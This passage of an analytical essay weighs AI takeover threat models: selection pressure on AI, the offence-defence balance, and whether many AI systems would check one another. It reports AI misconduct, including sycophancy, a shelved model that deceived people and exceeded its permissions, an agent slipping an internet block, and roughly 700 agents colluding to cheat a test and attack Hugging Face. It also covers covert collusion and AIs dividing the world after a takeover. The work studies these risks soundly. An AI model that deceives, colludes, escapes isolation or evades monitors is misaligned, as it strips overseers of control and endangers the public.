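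Horses must have kept a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but farmers kept far fewer of them. People, unlike horses, can own shares in the companies that make the machines replacing them, and can vote to tax those machines. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes several routes to disaster, including one in which AI displaces people from their jobs until they can't afford what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. This depends on voters and governments having the power to do it.

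### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could gradually lose this power. Their argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI that is hostile to people. In their account, economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Employers needed workers, who could strike. Governments needed soldiers and taxpayers, and had to keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work instead, this pressure weakens, even if nobody wants it to.

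The table of firms illustrates how that might happen. If every firm pays tax in proportion to its size, the government at first gets half its revenue from firms that depend on people, but only 3% fifty years later. Politicians would then have a strong financial reason to side with the automated firms when voters disagreed with them. The firms could also spend some of their profits on lobbying for rules that help them grow, which would strengthen that incentive. If people could never win their influence back, this would be a catastrophe in the sense used here, even though there might be no single disastrous event.

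An optimist can answer that people will have very capable AI advisers and, if alignment succeeds, can get honest advice on how to keep automation from eroding their influence. That helps, but a company that understands the problem may still automate, because if it refuses, it will lose business to competitors that automate. Countries face a milder version of the same problem if taxing automated firms slows their growth.

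The milder version may be manageable. Denmark taxes its economy heavily and supports its poorer citizens generously, and no rival that taxes and spends less has driven it out of existence. Competition among states is much less severe than competition among bacteria, and rich countries have often chosen to spend money on people who produce very little, such as the old and the sick. But voters made those choices while the state still needed most of them.

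*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of similar work by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people steadily lose power. This assumption looks doubtful. Millions of people who had lost their jobs would probably interrupt AI progress through elections, strikes or worse, and the early losses would come when people still had most of their leverage.

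The disagreement is largely about whether people would notice in time. A slow change in whom the government listens to is much harder to notice than a factory closing, especially if incomes are rising and the AI is pleasant to deal with. Kulveit and colleagues think people can prevent the outcome, but only with a lot of research, regulation and international coordination, which is nearly the opposite of leaving it to selection.

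### Would selection make AI selfish?

Selection also acts on the AI systems themselves. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection will shape the most influential systems, and that it tends to produce selfishness. He borrows three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI models meet all three because companies build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells.

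Hendrycks then argues that less scrupulous AIs can outcompete scrupulous ones, so it isn't enough for most developers to be careful. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells them not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, and they can also break the law when it's profitable. They may rarely do so, but over many decisions they will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy them or lose ground.

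A product can spread because it is useful or because it only appears useful. An agent that hides its mistakes may look better than one that reports them. An agent that has become embedded in a power grid or a payment system is harder to switch off, so more agents of that kind will survive. This selection can happen without anyone intending it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later restatement of the argument, counts it as selfish for AIs to help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs, because this reduces people's control.

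Hendrycks cites the same theorem of Fisher's as the founders of e/acc, and he agrees with them that variety speeds up adaptation, but he doesn't expect people to benefit. He accepts that teams of humans and AI, in which Verdon puts his hope, may do best at first, because varied groups make better decisions. But a jury is wiser than a single expert only if its members are competent, and he points out that adding toddlers to a jury of adults doesn't improve it.

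The argument's weak point is its use of the word "selfish". Hendrycks uses it for behaviour that helps an AI to propagate at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this, and he says this often includes automating a task and leaving a person jobless. This definition is broad enough to include a combine harvester. It is plausible that selection will favour AIs that are selfish in this broad sense, but catastrophe depends mostly on AIs that deceive people and seize power, and it takes more evidence to show that selection will favour those.

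*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, offers the most developed reply. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, ranging from bacteria that compete without anyone choosing the winners to animals whose breeder decides which of them reproduce. In *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares AI to dogs, which humans bred to be friendly and obedient. He expects developers to select for helpfulness even in a fierce race, because customers will still want AI that doesn't harm them.

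This is essentially the answer that Verdon gave Lex Fridman, with a better theory behind it. It is a good answer as long as people do the breeding. Boudry concedes, in a talk summary that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, that the pessimists are right about AIs that "go feral" and evolve blindly. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he finds it strange that people who worry about AI pay so little attention to evolution. His reason is that selection has a proven record of producing aggressive creatures, whereas he thinks instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions.

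Both sides therefore accept that selection without human direction would be dangerous, but they disagree about how much people will direct it. Competition may push companies to let AIs copy, modify and choose other AIs, because that is faster than waiting for a person to decide. Each such step makes the process less like dog breeding and more like natural selection.

Breeders also make mistakes. They selected bulldogs for flat faces, a trait they could see, and got dogs that struggle to breathe, which they hadn't thought about. Unlike a wolf, which can't fake tameness for ten generations, a capable AI could behave well whenever it suspects that someone is testing it. Selection would then favour AIs that pass tests, which are not necessarily safe.

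### Three decisions by AI companies

Companies already select among models, so their decisions give some evidence about who holds the leash.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model extremely sycophantic. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users reported that it supported even delusions and destructive ideas.

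The company's own explanation resembles an experiment on the selection premise. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers train a model by scoring its responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, they added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company then gave the model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users and released it.

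OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. No regulator appears in OpenAI's account, and four days is too short for much business to have gone to rivals. The company made the decision itself while users complained loudly in public. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the blogger Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about the story. He also quoted OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

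This is about the best case that a believer in market discipline could hope for. Anyone could see the flattery and post a screenshot of it, the company bore the embarrassment, and it had an older version ready to restore. Even so, customers caused the problem as well as helping to fix it, because they individually rewarded a model that told them they were right. People had to look at the model's behaviour as a whole to see what was wrong. OpenAI has since said that it will let concerns of this kind block a release even when the metrics look good.

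In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Competition seems to have driven this change, since the new condition is about rivals. Only the firm's own policy had committed it to a pause, and the firm could rewrite that policy. The change may still have been reasonable, because the world could end up less safe if a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead. But then the careful company can't safely keep its promise even if it wants to, which is how Hendrycks expects competition to erode safety. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined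 OpenAI's Sam Altman in calling for slower development across the industry, which a company would naturally prefer if it feared being the only one to stop.

That same month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes continued without asking the user, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and did not accurately report what it had done.

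Customers didn't make OpenAI cancel the release, because they never had the model, but their wishes may have contributed to the problem. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, on the need to balance staying within bounds against being lazy when a task gets difficult. The new model was less lazy, and OpenAI could presumably have sold it. Users want an agent that doesn't give up, but such an agent is also more likely to exceed its bounds.

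OpenAI also had a commercial reason to release the model. It competes with Anthropic for software developers, and it announced the cancellation the day before its own developers' conference. However, OpenAI had other new models, so the cancellation is less impressive than shelving its only good product would have been. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in the month and two more models the week before. A spokesperson said that others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

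None of these reports mentions a law that would have forbidden the release, but officials had called for stronger oversight after two OpenAI models broke out of a test in July and breached the developer platform Hugging Face. The spokesperson also promised to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry. The firm seems to have held the model back mainly because of its own standard, and partly because it feared what others might do. Boudry could fairly claim that the case supports his side, since the firm tested the model, disliked its behavior and kept it off the market, as a breeder might do with an ill-tempered animal.

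A company that withholds a model from the public still has the model, so withholding it protects people only from what it would do in customers' hands. Some of the incidents that worried officials happened before release. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training, not GPT-6.1 Astra, got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and some other uses of its most capable models. Because the agent was still in training, it had no customers who could have taken their business elsewhere.

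## Would many AI systems keep one another in check?

An AI with no customers to lose may still have rivals, and the balance premise depends on those rivals noticing and resisting an attempted takeover.

Having many AI systems check one another is appealing partly because it doesn't require every system to be aligned. Human societies contain thieves and people who try to seize power, and they mostly survive because everyone else combined is stronger. Napoleon beat most of the armies of Europe one or two at a time and lost when they combined. Nobody knows how to guarantee that alignment will work every time, so a safeguard that tolerates some failures would be very valuable.

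### Three versions of the premise

Verdon's version of the argument is mostly about power between people. He wants AI spread widely enough that nobody can use a much better system to control everyone else.

The case for open-weight models adds permanence. Companies merge, governments take them over, and a provider can cut off a customer. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. If the three leading labs became one tomorrow, outsiders would still have something fairly good to build on. (So would terrorists, who can also strip out an open model's safety training.)

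Buterin makes the most careful version of this argument in his reply to AI 2027. He objects that the scenario's leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's abilities barely change, even though it includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can do the much smaller job of fitting our buildings with protection against germs.

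The second-strongest AI can also deter an attack that it might not defeat. Buterin thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. Suppose such an AI values its present position at 60% of total victory and expects to lose everything if it attacks and fails. Attacking is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. A rival that cuts that chance from 95% to 50% prevents the attack, even though the rival would still lose half the time if attacked. Deterrence works less well against an AI that expects people to replace it next month, because that AI has little to lose.

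Buterin says his argument works only if local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control run physical security. He admits that this could go either way, because governments might get lazy and all depend on one supplier. If he is right, he thinks hostility to open-source AI becomes more dangerous, and so does the race to beat China, since a single dominant AI would leave nobody able to respond if it were misaligned. But he would not say that speeding up the most advanced AI is good just because it is done openly.

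### What a balance needs

A takeover is a contest between the AIs that attempt it and everyone who resists. Let *A* be the combined power of the attackers, *B* the combined power of the AIs that resist, *H* what people can do without AI, and *D* how much easier defence is than attack. The takeover fails if

*D* × (*B* + *H*) > *A*

Power here includes skill, the number of copies running, machines, money and political influence, so nobody could really measure it, but the formula is still useful for seeing what can go wrong. Suppose *D* is 1, *H* is negligible, the leading AI has a power of 40, and three rivals have 20 each. The rivals have 60 together, so the leader fails if it acts alone. If one rival joins it, the attackers have 60 and the defenders 40, and the takeover succeeds.

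A balance among AIs therefore protects people only if four conditions roughly hold:

1. The rivals are close to the leader in strength. Three rivals with a power of 10 each would lose to it even if they all resisted.
2. The systems don't share their failures. A flaw common to all of them could turn every defender into an attacker.
3. No group of AIs that is strong enough to take over would gain by doing so.
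4. At least some of the capable AIs are on people's side.

A large *D* would make all four less demanding, but that is the defence premise, which needs its own evidence.

The history of Poland suggests that AIs that block one another might not protect us if none of them is on our side. In the late eighteenth century Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals, and none of them could dominate the other two. They kept the balance of power among themselves by taking similar slices of Poland, until in 1795 there was no Poland left.

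### How close the rivals are

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong and answered it in the comments. He agreed that hostility to open source becomes riskier, that relying on one dominant AI is worrying, and that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular attack if it prepared carefully.

He doubts that such a rival would exist. He expects the leading companies to merge with the others, buy them or drive them out of business. He also fears that a six-month lead would be too big during such a fast takeoff. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even while AI was speeding up its own development.

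Several companies were that close in the spring of 2026, before any such acceleration had gone very far. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. These models successively had the highest score in its table:

| Released | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
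| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| Early February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| Late February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 156.6 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

The top place changed hands four times between November and March. Even then, it was unclear who was ahead, because Epoch's margins of error are wider than the gaps between models. GPT-5.5 Pro's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 156 to 167, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 154 to 165. At the end of April, the best models from Google, Anthropic and Meta were between 2.7 and 4.2 points behind OpenAI's. Epoch treats 8 points as about four months, so they were roughly six to nine weeks behind.

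Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI put their average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three in its earlier estimate. The lag seems to be longer in hacking, which would matter more in a takeover than most other skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that two recent Chinese models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for the best open model in October 2026.

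Other evidence suggests that the usual figures make open models look better than they are. The British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat one of the two models in the July study but did much worse than the leading American ones at offensive hacking. A comparison on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lag almost twice as far behind on private tests as on public ones. Some of that difference may come from testers using third-party hosts that run the open models badly.

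So the large American companies met Kokotajlo's three-month standard in April, and the open-weight models did not. But Epoch's scores are mostly for models that outsiders can use, and a company may have a much better one that only its staff can use. Power also depends on having the chips to run a model. A university that downloads a model as capable as the leader's but has a thousandth of the leader's chips can run only about a thousandth as many copies.

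Kokotajlo similarly argues that even if France secured its power grid against superintelligent hackers, it would still have to beat a huge robot army built in the world's two largest economies. Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher in the discussion, suggested that governments could at least buy military AI from several companies, so that no single system commanded every unit. That seems sensible regardless of the rest of the argument, though he doubted it would be enough.

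Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might take off, doubted that a six-month lag matters much. An AI that wants to take over by force needs factories and robots, which he expects to take years to build. If that takes three years, a rival six months behind will have AI at least as good as the leader's starting AI for two and a half of them. The leader's AI will also have improved, so the rival's AI helps most if defence doesn't require the very best AI and if people can see the factories being built. It helps much less if the leader spends its first six months persuading a government to merge all the AI projects. Davidson took Buterin's argument as a reason to oppose any such merger.

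### Whether they would all fail together

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different problem in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. He wrote that even hundreds or thousands of top AI companies, instead of a handful, would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

If five systems each have a 50% chance of being misaligned, and those chances are independent, the probability that all five are misaligned is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the five are always either all aligned or all misaligned, the probability is 50%. Adding a sixth system would halve the probability in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second.

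Many AI systems would probably keep one another partly in check, but the way weaker companies keep up may reduce this effect. They can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a shortcut called distillation, which The Decoder offers as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. A model trained this way can also pick up the stronger model's faults, and Demski noted that AIs already come to resemble one another when one model's output gets into another's training data. Distillation may therefore make rivals more equal in strength but less independent.

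Kokotajlo also expects the extra work of aligning advanced AI to set a company back by more than three months. If a careful company starts two months behind a careless one and spends four months on this work, it ends up six months behind, which is the gap he thinks is too big. Careless companies would then tend to have the strongest AI. Some of the work may make up for the delay, because customers like AI that does what they ask, and a rule requiring every company to do it would stop the careful ones from falling behind. Kokotajlo favours that kind of international coordination.

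People would also need to know which AIs to trust. Eli Lifland, who worked on AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, suggested that telling whether an AI is aligned may matter more than building an aligned human-level AI. Without a way to tell, a government with one loyal AI and one disloyal AI could hear each accuse the other and believe the wrong one.

Demski pointed out that the defences would also come from AIs, and that misaligned ones could deliberately do the work badly. Davidson thought this would be risky for them. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences and have human experts write their own list. If the experts thought of something excellent that the AI had missed, that would be suspicious, and the company could train the AI not to hold back.

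Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could easily list ten things OpenAI ought to do to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and that quite possibly it is doing none of them. Few people take this as proof of bad intentions, because organisations always have reasons for their priorities. An AI could also have reasons for its priorities. Finnveden answered that pressure works when nearly everyone applies it, so a company whose whole staff wanted the defences could probably get them. Kokotajlo granted this, but he had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted their AI and were worried about China. I think he is right that this kind of company is more likely, given how busy its leaders would be.

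### Whether they would combine against people

Finnveden's main worry was that several misaligned superintelligences would be motivated and able to cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. They wouldn't need to share a goal, because two AIs with different plans for the universe could agree to flip a coin for it, giving each a 50% chance. Unless their goals are exact opposites, both may prefer that to a world in which people can switch either of them off.

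Davidson asked why they would make this deal with each other and not with us. If even one conspirator went over to the human side, it could inform on all the others. A little arithmetic shows what its help might cost. Suppose four AIs plan a takeover with a 50% chance of success and an equal split. Each can expect an average of

0.5 × 1/4 = 12.5%

of the world's future resources. A guaranteed offer of anything above 12.5% would then tempt any one of them to defect, and people have to win over only one.

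The price falls if the AI cares less and less about each extra bit of wealth. If the value it puts on a share rises with the square root of that share, the conspiracy is worth 0.5 × √0.25 = 0.25 to it. A guaranteed share of 6.25% is worth the same, since √0.0625 is also 0.25. An AI that would be content with a single data centre would cost almost nothing. (The other conspirators could also raise their offer, of course.)

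Finnveden thought it unlikely that people would credibly offer an AI a large fraction of all future resources, even if the offer would save them. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argued that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence anyway, and that it would betray them once they stopped being useful.

Davidson's best reply is that conspirators also have trouble trusting one another. People have courts and laws that they intend to uphold, while an AI that lies to gain power gives its partners reason to doubt its promises. Revolutionaries often turn on one another after they win. Finnveden expects the AIs to avoid this problem by arranging for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, so that none has to rely on a promise.

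Deals with AIs therefore look most useful while people can still check what an informer tells them, for example by looking for evidence that another AI tried to copy itself onto outside computers. Finnveden thinks people would probably be unable to judge such accusations once AIs became capable enough. After that, offering AIs wealth won't help much unless some capable AI actually wants to help us.

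### Drexler's case for untrusted systems

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can arrange AI systems so that a conspiracy among them would fail. He set out the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and adapted it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He recalls that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

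Drexler wants to get trustworthy answers from AIs that nobody trusts individually. In his design, some AIs compete to propose plans and others compete to find faults in them. People choose a plan with advice from AIs, specialised AIs carry it out in small steps, and other AIs monitor the budget and the results. No single system has both a broad goal and the means to pursue it. Drexler calls such arrangements "open agencies" and contrasts them with a single opaque agent that does everything.

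He reasons that collusion is easier among a few similar AIs that can talk freely, see what the others did last time, and succeed even if some of them refuse to join. A designer can reverse each of these conditions by using many AIs with different training, allowing only a few channels between them, and keeping each one ignorant of most of the others' circumstances. Fixed models that treat every question as new can't base cooperation on how the others behaved before. And if any one auditor can expose a false answer, collusion succeeds only if every auditor joins.

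If 20 auditors each have a 10% chance of reporting a plot and decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If they are copies that always reach the same decision, the chance is still 10%.

A common objection is that very intelligent AIs may not need to communicate to collude. If all of them would do better by lying, each might work out that the others will see this too, and lie accordingly. Drexler's design makes such collusion harder by limiting what each AI knows, but it can't rule it out. It also seems more practical for AIs that answer questions than for agents that spend weeks working on the internet.

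Drexler's proposal also depends on deliberate design, because somebody has to choose the auditors and control the channels. In an open market, AI agents from different companies would message each other constantly, deal with the same partners repeatedly and have similar training, all of which Drexler expects to help collusion. His argument supports the claim that people could make many AIs check one another, but it gives Verdon much less reason to think this will happen if everyone just builds as much AI as possible.

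### The evidence on collusion

OpenAI's July 2026 accident gives some evidence of what happens when the channels are not under control. Two members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

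According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. They were taking a test of hacking skills and helped one another cheat on it. More than 50 agents had posted within a few hours of the first message, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the rest.

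The episode fits Drexler's list uncomfortably well:

| What should make collusion harder | What happened |
|---|---|
| Many participants have to cooperate | About 700 agents joined in |
| The plan fails if anyone stays out | About 500 agents stayed out, and the attack went ahead |
| The participants differ from one another | One internal model did most of the work |
| Communication is limited | The agents got round their isolation |
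| Each participant makes a single decision | The agents exchanged messages for days |

The large number of agents is easy to misread. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, and nearly all the rest came from a single internal model. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to reach the same conclusions, so agreement among seven hundred of them is closer to one decision repeated many times than to seven hundred separate decisions. Their agreement doesn't show how many of Google's or Anthropic's agents would have joined, since even GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same developer.

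The most common reason the agents gave in their reasoning for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scoring worked. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and they were not trying to seize power.

The incident is, however, relevant to a single company's AI. If a developer has 1,200 agents that are copies of one another, it should count them as roughly one system when judging whether they could fail together, but as 1,200 when judging how much power they have. It therefore shouldn't feel safer just because it can use some of them to watch the others. The incident also shows that AIs can break an isolation that their developer relied on, which is a problem for any plan, including Drexler's, that works by restricting which AIs can communicate with each other.

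One agent did refuse to take part, calling another agent's activity malicious in a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. This is encouraging, but its refusal didn't stop the attack. To act as a check, an agent in that position also needs to warn someone who can intervene.

*Colosseum* (2026) tested collusion in a more controlled way, giving two agents in a cooperative task a secret channel without telling them to use it against the group. For 58% of the models tested, the pair gained at the expense of the shared task. This rose to 79% when the agents were prompted to collude. Without that prompt, an AI judge noticed a clear increase in collusion in only 11% of the models, so reading what agents write may miss much of what they do.

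I wouldn't put too much weight on the 58%, because it counts any advantage above zero, and chance might have put about half the models above zero even if the channel had made no difference. The 79% is harder to dismiss, but those agents were doing roughly what the researchers had asked. The models also behaved differently from one another, which is slight evidence against Demski's fear that similar training will make them all fail together.

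Taking away the secret channel may not stop agents from colluding. In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), agents could communicate only through messages that others could see. Some of the most advanced models still found willing partners substantially more often than chance. They wrote messages vague enough that a willing partner could understand the hint but an innocent reader would see nothing definite to report.

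These are small games, and an AI that bends the rules in one might not join a conspiracy against humanity. They also test whether AIs can collude more than whether rivals with something to lose would choose to. Researchers could better test whether AIs would keep one another in check by pairing models from competing developers, rewarding each for exposing the other, and counting how often they did.

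## Does technology favour defence over attack?

The harder it is to defend than to attack, the stronger the defenders must be to stop a takeover. A few fairly weak AIs may be enough to keep a power station safe if protecting it takes a tenth as much effort as breaking into it, but even strong ones may fail if protecting it takes ten times as much. Buterin's d/acc and Andreessen's proposal to use AI against hackers and terrorists both depend on the defence premise, that technology can make defence easier relative to attack.

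*Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, a summary of his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, suggests that d/acc goes back to the Mohists, a school of philosophers in ancient China who helped cities build better walls. The walls made invasions less deadly until siege weapons improved enough to overcome them, so a real advantage for defence can be temporary.

### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

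Scholars of war use the term "offence-defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending, and they often measure it by spending. If an invader needs to spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Anyone who quotes a single ratio assumes that it is the same at every scale, so that an invader would need $6 million to defeat a neighbour that had spent $2 million.

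Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, dropped that assumption. One of their measures of the balance is

R = D / A_min

where D is what the defender invests and A_min is the least the attacker must invest to reach some chosen level of success. A higher R means an easier attack. They then asked how R changes as D grows.

A wall along a country's whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because invaders will go round the end of the shorter wall. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through the gap in 1940.

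Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in hacking. A zero-day is a flaw in a program that an attacker knows about and the people responsible for the program don't. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D of them, also at random. On average the attacker is left with

A × (1 − D/N)

If there are 100 flaws and both sides always search equally hard, this gives:

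| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

If an attacker and a defender both look for coins in a large field, they will rarely pick up the same one at first, so the attacker keeps nearly everything it finds. Once the defender has searched most of the field, the attacker has few coins to itself. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this shift offensive-then-defensive scaling. It matters for AI because a better tool for finding flaws has the same effect as extra effort and moves both sides down the table. In the last row, the attacker gets nothing even if it makes a hundred times the defender's effort.

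The result assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but programmers add them every day. On the other hand, if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

Missile defence doesn't follow this pattern. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and 1,000 against 1,000 produce 100. More spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker, unless the defender can put enough interceptors in the air to stop every missile. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it can, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

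So growth in AI doesn't automatically favour defence, but it tends to where the defender can close every gap and keep it closed, as might be possible in software. Garfinkel and Dafoe left biological attacks, and hacking that works by fooling people, to future research, so their result doesn't settle whether AI favours defence in biology or persuasion.

Even in cyber defence, some theory challenges the view that technology favours defenders. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a contest in which the attacker's AI can also erode the defender's. The more the defender invests, the more there is to erode, so a defender's initial advantage can shrink as it spends more. For example, a company that relies on AI to screen its email gives hackers a strong reason to learn how to fool that AI.

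*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people also use "offense-defense balance" to mean the amount of damage, the difficulty of an attack and several other things. It concludes that asking which side is ahead is probably not very useful, since the goal either way is to help defence. This doesn't undermine Buterin's programme, which is a plan for changing the balance. But anyone who expects safety because technology favours defence needs to know where the balance will end up.

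### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known argument that technological progress could end badly. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We haven't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and we can't put a ball back once we have drawn it.

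Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Nothing we knew about technology in general in 1933 ruled this out. Szilard could have begged other physicists to keep quiet, but he would have had to tell them why. Governments could have closed physics departments, but idle students would have worked out the reason. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might have banned glass.

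Bostrom hypothesises that some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely as long as the world stays roughly as it is. At present, states can't watch everyone closely enough to stop every small group, and they can't reliably cooperate when their security is at stake. A few people would also destroy civilisation even if they had to suffer greatly for it. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half the world's output for over a decade, so it need not be a catastrophe in the sense used here. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

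Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, cannot be deterred. If each of them could destroy a city and the police stopped 99% of them, about 80 cities would still be destroyed. Humanity could survive that, but it might not survive 80 releases of a disease if one release were enough to kill billions. Bostrom imagines a case in which five semi-skilled people could make such a disease in a year. Stopping nearly all attacks works well against burglary, but it would not be enough against such a disease.

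Buterin borrowed the principle of putting protective technology first from Bostrom, who is less hopeful about it. Bostrom thinks it can buy time but isn't a solution on its own if destruction is still easier than protection once technology is fully developed. His general remedy is much stronger policing and global government. He leaves the obvious objections for another time, but calculates that if it cost about $140 a year to monitor one person continuously, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1% of its income.

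Buterin has a strong reason to hope the hypothesis is false, because he dislikes this remedy so much, but he also has an answer to the calculation about the 8,000 people. Police have to stop each attacker separately, whereas if clean air and better immunity prevent a disease from spreading, every attack with that disease fails, however many people try. This answer works only if such protection exists and people adopt it.

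### The three conditions in Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin applies this thinking to a hostile superintelligence. He sets aside when AI will arrive and whether it is dangerous by default, goes through germs, hacking and persuasion, and concludes that none of them would give the leading AI a certain victory. For his countermeasures to save more than a few hobbyists, three things have to be true:

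- Local authorities run physical security, including protection against germs and drones, and the leading AI doesn't control them all.
- The leading AI can't hack everyone else's defences and disable them at once.
- The leading AI doesn't control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to work on defence.

If each of the three conditions had an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance that all three held would be only 34%. In practice the conditions are probably linked. An AI that controls what officials believe could persuade them to buy all their security from its maker, and an AI that breaks into the news system could control what they believe.

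Whether security stays local is mostly a political choice. Buterin's other two conditions depend much more on the technology.

### Germs

In AI 2027, an AI releases a dozen diseases in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed until they have infected almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. This plan fails if someone notices the diseases before the AI triggers them, or if the diseases can't spread.

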